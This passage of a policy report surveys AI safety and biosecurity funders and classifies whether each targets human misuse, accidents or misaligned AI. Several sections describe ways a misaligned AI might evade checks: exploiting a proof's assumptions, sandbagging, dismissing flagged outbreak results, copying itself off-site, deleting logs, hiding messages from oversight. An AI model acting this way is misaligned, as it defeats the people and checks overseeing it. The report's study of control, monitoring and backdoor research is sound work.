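The way the teams are supposed to work still follows much of the 2024 plan. AI systems will write most of the code and proofs, and ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A small checker can test a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Dalrymple adds that a checker will be harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because the AI has to prove that the code is correct in all cases, not only the ones somebody thought to test.

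This partly answers Kokotajlo's objection to Buterin that misaligned AIs might build the defences. It also improves on the automatic checks that Zhang and colleagues examined, which let many faulty patches through. A misaligned AI trying to hide a way around a proven property would have to break the mathematics or the checker.

It could more easily exploit whatever the proof takes for granted. In ARIA's private-network example, the proof would show that only authorised devices can connect, but it would assume that the process of issuing identities can be trusted. An AI that helped to run that process could issue itself an identity and connect, and the proof would still be valid. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and she is funding tools to help people examine them. A proof about source code also doesn't rule out a fault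 that appears when a computer translates the code into machine instructions, or a flaw in the chip, so ARIA wants later proofs to cover the translation and the chip as well.

A checker also can't make an AI do its best. It can reject a false proof, but it can't detect when a misaligned system pretends that it can't find a true one, or works hard on unimportant components and slowly on the ones that would hinder it. Ammann admits that "how aligned and reliable these systems are" still determines how much the program can get out of them. Her open questions include whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The program therefore still depends on misalignment staying mild, although it no longer treats misalignment as the main threat to society.

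The thesis allows for a return to the older plan. Once the tools are good enough, Ammann wants to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices, where a verified system might consist of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. This design is close to the 2024 gatekeeper, but it does not include the international agreement.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA has a second program relevant to misaligned AI, and it is nearly as large. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a call for proposals ARIA published in February, puts the budget at £49.8 million. The program funds tools that let AI agents deal with one another safely on behalf of their users. For example, a person's agent might send financial records to a lender's agent and receive cryptographic proof that the lender deleted them after making its decision.

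ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind the call, leaves AI alignment to the industry and focuses on coordination. Its writers, Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, believe they can make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". They also want researchers to define "agentic adversaries" mathematically, for instance by how far ahead an agent can plan. An agent on the other side of a deal may be hostile because its owner is a fraudster, because it is misaligned, or because it is bargaining hard for an honest client. The tools do not have to distinguish among these cases, because a cryptographic commitment binds the agent in all three.

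Testing will take place in an Arena with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents score points for completing tasks without breaking their users' security rules, while red-team agents try to make them break the rules. Contestants enter the red-team agents and set their goals, so the tests represent attacks by people using AI.

| Program | Stated adversary | Assumed adversary | Tested adversary | Main label |
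|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Misaligned AI | The AI controller itself | None specified | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 cybersecurity call | Human attackers using AI; misaligned AI mentioned | None for proofs | Human red team using AI | Actor-agnostic |
| Scaling Trust | Other parties' agents; misaligned AI mentioned | None for cryptographic tools | AI agents that contestants direct | Actor-agnostic |

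Scaling Trust only loosely fits the definition of a defensive-technology program. Some of its tools protect people from other people's agents, but much of its funding will go toward making agents better at negotiating and at designing security measures by themselves. Obadia and Greco list the ability to hide communication from oversight among agents' advantages over people. They also worry that teaching agents cryptography could help "unaligned agents or malicious actors" collude against humans. The same training could also help protect users from misaligned agents.

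## Whom do biosecurity funders expect to cause a pandemic?

Now that AI can answer expert questions in biology, most biosecurity funders write about people who might use it to engineer a virus. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also names AI agents as possible attackers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, warns about AI models that escape human control, but in its plans for model safety rather than biosecurity. Long before AI had this expertise, funders had to plan for other dangers, since a pandemic can also start when someone catches a virus from an animal or a laboratory worker makes a mistake.

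### What the main defences assume about an attacker

Four kinds of defence recur in these funders' plans. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, laboratories can sequence samples to spot an outbreak early, people can wear masks or breathe cleaner air, and drug developers can produce vaccines and treatments quickly. Screening has two rows in the table because its two checks depend on different assumptions.

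| Defence | How it works | What it assumes about the attacker | Does it work against an unknown germ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer check on DNA orders | The supplier verifies who is buying | A person or firm with an identity to verify | Yes, because it looks only at the buyer |
| Sequence check on DNA orders | The supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences | Someone who has to buy from a supplier that screens | Not always |
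| Early detection by sequencing | Laboratories read the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs | Nothing | Yes |
| Protective equipment and cleaner air | Masks, filters and disinfectants keep germs out of people's lungs | Nothing | Yes, if the germ spreads through the air |
| Rapid countermeasures | Developers make a vaccine, drug or test | Nothing | Usually only after scientists have identified it |

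Funders often ask for "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work against any germ, including one nobody has seen before. Such defences aren't always actor-agnostic, meaning effective no matter who releases the germ. Customer checks, for example, apply to every order whatever the germ, but they need the customer to be a person or a company. The reverse is true of a vaccine against a single virus, which works no matter who released the virus but may be useless against any other.

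Checking the sequences in DNA orders can stop a dangerous order from anyone, but only if the supplier does the check. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan legislation in the United States to make this screening mandatory. Such a law would hinder any attacker who needs to buy DNA, whether human or AI.

Masks and filters can protect people regardless of who causes a pandemic. But a stockpile of masks is of limited use until somebody notices the outbreak, because people have to put them on in time. Countermeasures also depend on laboratories and factories continuing to work while people fall ill.

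### Coefficient Giving's three sources of danger

By March 2026 Coefficient Giving had made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, according to a copy of its fund page on the reference site Longterm Wiki. In its *Request for Proposals: Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it expects to give more than $100 million in 2026. The call covers four kinds of work: protection against transmission, technical safeguards and governance, policy, and training and events that bring more people into the field.

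Under technical safeguards, Coefficient Giving wants to reduce the risk of "terrorists, states, or AI agents" acquiring powerful biological weapons. In a forum post about the call, Coefficient writes that AI could make it easier for bad actors to pursue new weapons (human misuse, in this report's terms) and that AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology in harmful ways" (misaligned AI). It adds that even well-intentioned scientists could cause a catastrophe, for example by creating mirror bacteria (accident).

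No other funder in this group says so plainly that an AI might be the attacker. But the statement has little visible effect on the work Coefficient asks for. The call offers 28 hypothetical projects as examples, and none is specific to an AI acting on its own. Several presuppose people:

- regular tests of whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards
- better ways to tell legitimate users of AI from harmful ones
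- laws that require DNA suppliers to know their customers
- methods to detect and disrupt bioterrorists

Coefficient also says its work on risky technology is more often about AI systems that help malicious groups. The call's main label is therefore human misuse, and misaligned AI and accident are recorded as mentions. Some of the proposed work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, restrains AI and falls outside the definition of defensive technology.

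The plans for masks and air do fit the definition, and they would be useful even without an attacker. Coefficient wants equipment that cuts the amount of germs people inhale by orders of magnitude and can be deployed widely at short notice. Its low-cost examples include an air cleaner that uses household textiles instead of proper filters, an open-source sensor that measures particles inside a mask, and a gel that disinfects a room much as an air freshener scents it. Among past grantees, ProEquip works on mask stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity develops several ways to suppress transmission.

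Mirror bacteria partly explain this emphasis, because they might persist throughout the environment instead of passing only from person to person. Buterin admitted that his biological arguments against an AI takeover didn't cover mirror life. Coefficient is paying for protection against mirror bacteria, although it presents them mainly as something scientists might create by mistake.

Sequencing, ultraviolet disinfection, rapid tests and countermeasures that work against many germs are outside Coefficient's core priorities in 2026. It will consider such proposals but is much less likely to fund them. It used to fund a wider range of work. An older grant list, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $2.3 million to the drug company Exscientia for work on interferon lambda, one of the body's own antiviral signals, $570,000 to the non-profit SecureBio for an early-warning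 project, and $30,000 to Synonym Bio for research on food production. None of these grants' titles identifies, or needs to identify, an attacker.

### Sentinel Bio, CEPI and a British laboratory

Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* describes $1,076,000 that an outside donor gave to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on the advice of Sentinel Bio, another biosecurity grant-maker. The money supports the Center's research and its advice to senior officials on pandemics and other biological risks. That wording could cover any source of danger, so the stated adversary is "none". The grant pays for policy work, not technology.

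The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines, and its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within about three months of a new threat. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI is applying GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, to this mission. One target is the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026 and has no licensed vaccine.

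CEPI is preparing for a natural virus. Like the work of Balvi, Buterin's Covid fund, its vaccines would also help after an engineered outbreak, but CEPI isn't developing them because of AI. Its scientists do use AI as a tool and have to trust it, so Kokotajlo's objection about who builds the defences applies mildly, although clinical trials can expose a vaccine that doesn't work.

The model access comes through a program that OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as a way to give defenders better tools. Like many of the company's cyber-defence contributions, it is support in kind. The British government's new AI biosecurity laboratory has a similar mix of cash and in-kind support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and model access from the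 two companies, so as little as a third of the total may be cash.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program

The OpenAI Foundation became one of the world's richest charities in October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring left it with a stake in the company then worth about $130 billion. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience the same month, without a timetable. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* compares this with the $7.6 million the non-profit gave away in 2024.

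The $1 billion covers AI resilience, life sciences, jobs and community programs, and the March announcement didn't set a separate amount for resilience. A few months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That figure is the best indication of the program's size, and if all of it counts towards the pledge, it is about 13% of the $1 billion minimum.

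Zaremba divides the work into biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. He compares it to how societies learned to live with fire and electricity by adding hydrants, building codes, insulated wires and circuit breakers. He has also been using a memoir of the campaign to eradicate smallpox as a guidebook, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. His precedents involve accidents and natural hazards, which do not deliberately adapt to defences, although his text on biosecurity is mostly about malicious people.

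#### Biosecurity

In March the OpenAI Foundation described the biological danger as "both naturally occurring and AI enabled outbreaks". In a later essay, Zaremba narrows the aim to helping prevent engineered pandemics and attributes the threat to "bad actors" and "malicious actors" who misuse AI. The aim no longer includes natural outbreaks, though most of the equipment would also help against them.

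Zaremba concludes from the threat of misuse that the Foundation should favour pathogen-agnostic defences. AI could help people create many different biological threats, so preparing only for the familiar ones would be unwise. He wants to make dangerous expertise, equipment and materials harder to get, to find new outbreaks sooner, and to improve masks, indoor air and medical countermeasures. Of these measures, only keeping materials out of malicious hands clearly depends on who the attacker is.

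#### Cybersecurity, model safety and young people

In cybersecurity, the Foundation plans to help important institutions that can't afford the protection that large companies have. OpenAI's Daybreak program offers credits to many of the same kinds of organisation. Zaremba describes the danger as AI's coding ability "in the wrong hands", which means human misuse. He adds that the Foundation is preparing for "novel security challenges" from artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He doesn't specify those challenges, but they might include an AI that attacks on its own.

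He is much more explicit when he discusses model safety. He writes that if this work goes wrong, models can "break out", deceive people or pursue goals their designers didn't intend. The planned response is independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research. These measures all restrain or examine the AI, which matches the division of labour in the Singapore Consensus.

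Zaremba also says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now considers alignment only one part of what is needed. The other strands address harms that would remain even if AI models did what their users asked. He doesn't present masks or sequencing as a backup in case alignment fails, although they could serve as one.

The funding for work on young people supports research into how AI affects their learning, relationships and development. This work involves no adversary, and "accident" is the closest label for it.

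#### Which grants has the Foundation made?

The largest resilience grant with a named recipient and sum is $17.2 million to SecureBio for early detection. Zaremba promised to name the other recipients soon. In autumn 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as the latest news on resilience. A news list from the foundation covered health data, farming forecasts and community projects, but had no post devoted to resilience grants. People outside the foundation cannot yet tell how the $130 million is divided between protecting people and making models safer.

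Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two earlier AI safety grants from the Foundation, both made in 2024: $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Together they made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million the Foundation gave that year.

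OpenAI the company has its own biosecurity projects, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. It led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a startup that wants defences to improve at least as fast as the abilities of people who would use AI to harm others. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI had backed Valthos, which makes biosecurity software, a month earlier. Both are investments rather than grants, and the article describes the adversary as "bad actors".

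In August 2026 OpenAI also awarded grants to 14 outside projects, which it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, for a way to share information across borders about AI-related biological risks. The 14 grants total $1 million in cash, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. NTI's Hayley Severance said she worried about sophisticated groups becoming able to do even more sophisticated things.

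### A warning within three days

SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains what the Foundation's $17.2 million will buy. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which captures a wide range of the genetic material in a sample, so no one has to choose beforehand what to look for, as they do in ordinary surveillance, which tests for germs on a list. SecureBio's staff and partners collect wastewater and nasal swabs, sequence them, and search the results for signs of a new or engineered germ.

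This now takes fourteen days from sample to usable result, and SecureBio wants to cut it to three. If infections doubled every four days, an outbreak would grow to nearly seven times its size in the eleven days saved. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of cloud computing, and little from new research.

The grant will also pay for more sequencing. SecureBio's laboratory can process over 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because the consumables are expensive. The target is 80 billion pairs of DNA readings a week and nasal swabs from three more cities. Even then, the network would fall far short of protecting a whole country, which SecureBio says would take much more money. The aim for now is to show that a fast system is possible and what a larger one would cost.

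Sequencing passes the swap test as long as the attacker can't interfere with the system. That condition matters more for an AI attacker, because SecureBio already uses AI to analyse the results that its software flags. A misaligned model could dismiss a flagged result that was a real threat. SecureBio plans to use a human red team, made up of its own staff and outside consultants, to look for gaps that an attacker might exploit.

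SecureBio also evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risk. This is awkward because the wealth of one of its funders is mostly OpenAI stock. SecureBio has put detection and model evaluation under separate leaders and budgets, and says the grant places no limits on what its staff may publish.

| Program | Stated source of danger | Assumed adversary | Tested adversary | Main label |
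|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 call | Human misuse; accident and misaligned AI mentioned | Human for customer checks, none for masks and air | Human groups, in proposed tests of AI safeguards | Human misuse |
| Sentinel Bio, Johns Hopkins grant | None specified | Not specified | None | Unclear |
| CEPI, vaccines | Natural outbreaks | None | None | Actor-agnostic |
| OpenAI Foundation, biosecurity | Human misuse; nature mentioned | None for detection, masks and air | Human red team, planned | Actor-agnostic |
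| OpenAI Foundation, cybersecurity | Human misuse | Not specified | None specified | Human misuse (weak evidence) |
| OpenAI Foundation, model safety | Misaligned AI | The AI model itself | None specified | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
| OpenAI Foundation, young people | None | None | None | Accident |

### How much does AI help a novice?

Funders most often cite the danger of a person whom AI makes more capable. Zaremba and Coefficient Giving both warn that AI could lower the barriers to creating a biological weapon. A randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, published in 2026, tested part of this idea by comparing those who had AI help with those who did not. The researchers found no significant difference on their main measure.

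This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that anyone with a chatbot can do an expert's laboratory work. Biology involves manual skill, and a beginner doesn't gain that skill, or learn to notice that a culture has gone wrong, by reading a correct answer.

But a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. If, hypothetically, 8 of 76 people had succeeded without AI and 15 of 77 with it, the success rate would have nearly doubled, but the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and later models are far more capable. In SecureBio's evaluations, the leading models now score higher than every human expert did in their own field. These scores are a reason to repeat the trial with newer models, though they don't show that a beginner could carry out the work.

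Novices are only part of the threat. Severance is worried about skilled groups, and Coefficient has called for studies of whether AI can help experts work with dangerous germs that are new to them. Someone who already has the manual skill might gain much more from good advice than a beginner would, but the trial can't show whether that is true.

The result also has some bearing on misaligned AI, though that wasn't the trial's purpose. An AI without control of an automated laboratory would need people to do the physical work, and those people might not know what it was for. If AI advice adds little to what novices can do, an AI that relied on novices would face the same obstacle. But it might not need them if it could deceive trained staff or hire a laboratory.

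### The case for biological defence against an AI

Buterin made the fullest argument that air filters, sensors and vaccines could help against a misaligned AI. Coefficient Giving agrees that an AI might use biology to do harm, but it doesn't describe how or why an AI agent would obtain a weapon. Still, an obvious reason to single out biology is that a disease can kill people and leave computers, power lines and factories intact.

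SecureBio reaches a similar conclusion by looking at cybersecurity. It notes that AI at first helped criminals who still directed each step. A few months later, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that needed little human intervention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Because scores on cyber and biology tasks have risen together, SecureBio thinks biology could follow the same path, perhaps quickly. It concludes that the world needs defences that "don't depend on any single company's safeguards".

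The attack that Anthropic reported was human misuse, since people chose to launch it. The break-ins during tests are closer to misalignment, but SecureBio uses them to show what AI models can do and doesn't discuss what goals they might pursue. Its reasoning therefore supports preparing for more capable attackers in general, and readers can accept it whether they worry about misaligned AI or only about terrorists.

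The step from cyber to biology is the weakest part of the argument. An AI agent can attack a computer entirely through software, and it can try thousands of times in an hour. To cause an outbreak, it would need materials, equipment and weeks of physical work, with people nearby who might notice. Scores on cyber and biology tests can therefore rise together even if the real dangers don't. The novice trial suggests that, at least as of 2025, there is still a wide gap between knowing how to do the lab work and being able to do it.

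An AI might also have a reason to avoid a pandemic. As long as people run the power stations and repair the data centres, a disease that kills them would threaten the AI too. This reason weakens as robots improve, and it wouldn't restrain an AI that plans badly or doesn't care about its own survival.

Whoever the attacker is, AI companies may feel less pressure to make their own models safe if outside defences look strong, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on one of those companies. But the SecureBio grant would be a poor excuse for weaker safeguards, because it would provide earlier warning without preventing a release or treating patients.

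A funder who took the threat from misaligned AI seriously might still fund different defences from one who did not. Customer checks would look less valuable, as would detection systems that leave the final judgement to an AI model. Masks and simple air cleaners would look more valuable because they need no identity check, network connection or advance knowledge of the germ. Coefficient's 2026 priorities come close to that ranking, but they would work equally well for defence against mirror bacteria, which is the example Coefficient gives.

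## Which programs treat misaligned AI itself as the threat?

Some funders name misaligned AI as the main danger, and one joint fund has awarded about £27 million for research on it. Almost all of this work changes AI systems or supervises them at the organisations that build and use them. Funded work on an AI that has already escaped its developer's control is mostly studies, plans and exercises.

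### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025, nine months after the Institute's Systemic Safety Grants, which had excluded work on AI models. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* identifies the threat as "misaligned AI systems". Applicants must address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

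Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers tries to copy itself to a machine that the company doesn't control. Blocking the copy would be an example of what researchers call AI control, while training the agent never to try would be alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes the scope as research that contributes to "AI alignment and control", which suggests work on the AI itself rather than on protecting its possible victims. Read literally, the question about blocking attempts could also cover software patches or checks on DNA orders, since either might stop an AI from doing something dangerous. None of the five selection criteria requires applicants to test their work against a particular adversary.

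The fund started with just over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. OpenAI and Anthropic barely mention misaligned AI as an attacker when they announce cyber-defence programs, but both help pay for research on it here, so those announcements are poor evidence that they dismiss the danger.

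The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, its staff helped those applicants improve their plans, and it funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners are in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was about £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant. A grant could include computing credits as well as cash, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

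The future of the fund is less clear. In February the UK AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total available, and both it and the government promised a second round that summer. By mid-August the Institute reported in *The Alignment Project* that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million and that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. It gave no reason there, but if the first round used up all the money, a second would have needed new contributions. The Institute still expects to run other academic grant programs, but the notice doesn't describe their subjects.

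#### Three of the 60 projects

The three projects in the Institute's announcement show how broadly it interprets alignment. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or follow a hidden agenda.

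Physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach, and some of those solutions may be misaligned. The Stanford method is designed to make the outcome follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results.

A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT studies rules and incentives around AI systems in use. For example, designers can build an AI to forget, which gives them a way to influence its behaviour that they wouldn't have with a human employee.

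None of these projects protects a third party from an AI that somebody else has released. The other 57 may differ from these three, but the scope of the call makes it unlikely that many of them work on such protection.

### Coefficient Giving's preference for accidents over attacks

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research, issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, is unusually clear about which threat it is meant to address. The funder lists 21 research areas and stars its favourites (Open Philanthropy, 2025). One starred area covers cases where a language model breaks its developer's rules. The funder cares more about cases where nobody was trying to make the model misbehave than about jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something forbidden. It calls the first a safety problem and the second a security problem.

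Open Philanthropy also wants "competent violations", in which a model pursues a goal rather than making a mistake. For example, a model might delete a log to hide what it has done, and find another way if the first attempt fails. Such a model is close to an adversary, and better abilities would make it more dangerous. A model that deletes the wrong file because it misunderstood a request has had something closer to an accident, and Open Philanthropy expects such mistakes to become rarer as models improve.

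Another starred area is control evaluations, which test whether developers could use an AI safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. A blue team designs a system for getting useful work from AI models and chooses how to supervise them. A red team decides how the supposedly misaligned models behave and tries to make them cause harm before the blue team shuts them down.

Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why an AI might be untrustworthy: prompt injection, tampering with its training data, and misalignment that arises without any attacker. Control methods can help with all three, but the funder says it is most interested in misalignment, which changes how defences are tested. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can fail many times and open another account. In a control evaluation, the red team usually has to succeed before the blue team catches it once, because a developer who catches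 a model attempting sabotage can shut it down. The blue team's task is therefore much easier than preventing every jailbreak.

These evaluations are also closer to a realistic test of a misaligned AI than the penetration tests in the cyber-defence programs. The model starts inside its developer's own systems, as a misaligned model probably would, with legitimate work to do. But people still supply its hostile intent. Open Philanthropy suggests, among other projects, an evaluation in which the red team gives the model fewer hints about how to attack, which would leave more of the planning to the model.

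Researchers can also build a misaligned model on purpose, by training it to behave badly when it encounters a certain trigger. Others then try to detect or remove the behaviour. Open Philanthropy compares this to challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. If a method fails on a planted problem, there is little reason to trust it on one that arose naturally. Success is harder to interpret, since natural misalignment might look different from what researchers planted.

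Some of the remaining areas are harder to assign to one threat. Unlearning, for instance, removes knowledge from a model. A developer might remove virology to hinder a terrorist, or remove information about how companies monitor their models to hinder the model itself. Open Philanthropy notes that existing methods don't reliably remove the information in either case.

A funder's interest in misalignment also doesn't determine what its money supports. The research organisation FAR.AI distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to other researchers. Of the four projects listed in FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, one tries to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. The other three deal at least partly with attacks on models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

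The Alignment Project is large by the standards of this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in the year before the British fund opened. The initial British contribution was larger than that, although Transformer calls Open Philanthropy the largest philanthropic funder in this area. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

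### One fund for several dangers

The AI Safety Fund has a more mixed purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, reports in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that more than $5 million went to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as deepfakes.

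Only one title clearly refers to misaligned AI. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, received money to build "scheming monitors". Scheming means that an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, and the monitors are meant to detect this without looking inside the model.

Only one title clearly describes a defence in the outside world, and it belongs to a different project. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect dangerous proteins that imitate other proteins. A detector like this would probably work whether the threat came from a human or a misaligned AI.

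Most of the remaining projects measure what AI models can do. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Either a criminal or a misaligned AI could use those abilities. Two projects compare or measure people's performance with AI tools, which fits human misuse better. Two more examine groups of AI agents and how to oversee or regulate them. The titles don't support a single main label, so the fund's main threat is recorded as "unclear", and misaligned AI is recorded as a mention.

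The fund may not make many more grants of either kind. The Meridian Institute, which used to manage it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum now runs the fund directly and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

### Why the US military funds alignment research

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was designed with human attackers in mind, but the agency also pays for research on AI systems that disobey their operators. One small example, a pilot project called AICRAFT run by the company AE Studio, offered six researchers in alignment, control or interpretability a team of engineers for two weeks each to test ideas that might otherwise go untried. Each researcher contributes about two hours a week and receives $1,000, and the most promising pilot may get another three months.

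AE Studio argues that misalignment matters to the military because an army can't rely on an AI that follows hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. The military therefore has a practical reason to care about misalignment even if it doesn't expect an AI takeover. But solving that problem could also increase the danger of human misuse, because a weapon that always obeys its commander may be more dangerous to everyone else.

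AI Forge is a larger program that DARPA and the US National Science Foundation developed with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out 15 research challenges for university teams. DARPA based them partly on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. There are five challenges each on interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness" (keeping an AI system working while someone attacks it).

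The five interpretability challenges mainly concern failures. Researchers are to find out why a system made a decision, trace mistakes that appear only after many steps, and check scientific results that human experts can't easily judge. A misaligned model might cause some of these failures, but bad data or an unfamiliar situation might too, so the closest label for this part of the program is "accident".

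DARPA's control challenges address misaligned AI more directly. In one, DARPA tells designers of secure environments for AI agents to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, because of "internal misalignment" between its learned goals and its operator's intentions or because of unpredictable behaviour during long tasks. One proposed use of these environments is to limit the harm if an AI scientist "exhibits rogue behavior". In another challenge, DARPA asks for tests for deception and for changes in a system's goals, including in agents that behave differently because they recognise a test.

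For robustness, DARPA wants protection against "human and AI-driven adversaries". The details mostly describe people or organisations that use AI to attack, though the phrase sounds like a reference to misaligned AI. These attackers might poison training data, take over one agent in a group, or use an AI to probe a system thousands of times a second. The defences would often work the same way against an AI that attacked without anyone's orders. But they protect the military's AI rather than the public, so they aren't defensive technologies in the sense used here.

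AI Forge projects can last up to a year. In its request for information, DARPA expected budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the program's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle. In August 2026, the page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there were no results to compare with the stated threats.

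The program has since revised its challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, including one on controlling AI systems that do research and experiments by themselves. All nine titles concern the operator's own AI systems or their results, and none refers to finding or stopping an AI that has escaped from another operator.

### Where the funded work acts

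Defences against misaligned AI differ in where they operate. Work on the model itself tries to change its goals or make its reasoning easier to understand. Developers and users can also monitor the model from outside and limit its access. If an AI escapes its developer's control, somebody has to deal with it in the outside world.

In the earlier example of the agent that manages a company's servers, better training might keep the agent from trying to copy itself, and a monitor might notice the attempt. But if the copy reaches a rented machine in another country, neither the company's training nor its monitor can stop it. The owner of that machine has to notice an unusual customer, the authorities have to decide what they are dealing with, and other companies have to keep the agent out of their systems.

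| Program | Stated adversary | Assumed adversary | Tested adversary | Where the work acts | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Misaligned AI | The AI itself | None specified | On and around the model | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical safety call | Misaligned AI; human attackers mentioned | The AI itself | Models that a red team makes hostile | On and around the model | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
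| AI Safety Fund, 11 grants | Varies by project | Varies by project | Not specified | Mostly tests of AI; one detector in the outside world | Unclear |
| AICRAFT | Misaligned AI | The AI itself | None specified | On and around the model | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
| AI Forge, control | Misaligned AI | The AI agent itself | Red teams looking for deception, planned | On and around the model | Misaligned AI (restraint) |
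| AI Forge, interpretability | None; failures of any cause | None | None specified | On and around the model | Accident |
| AI Forge, robustness | Human and AI-driven attackers | Attackers who manipulate an AI system | Adaptive attacks, planned | On and around the model | Human misuse |

The protein detector is the only clear example of a project that defends the world outside the model against misaligned AI, though its title doesn't mention misaligned AI. Patches, masks and early-warning systems also work outside the model, but their funders mostly intended them for other threats.

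### What if an AI is already at large?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have examined this situation in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each with different participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They first had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, for unknown reasons.

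Participants wanted very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This limits actor-agnostic defence, because a government can't decide whom to threaten, arrest or negotiate with until it knows who is responsible. If it mistakes a rogue AI for a Chinese operation, it might retaliate against a country that the same AI is also attacking.

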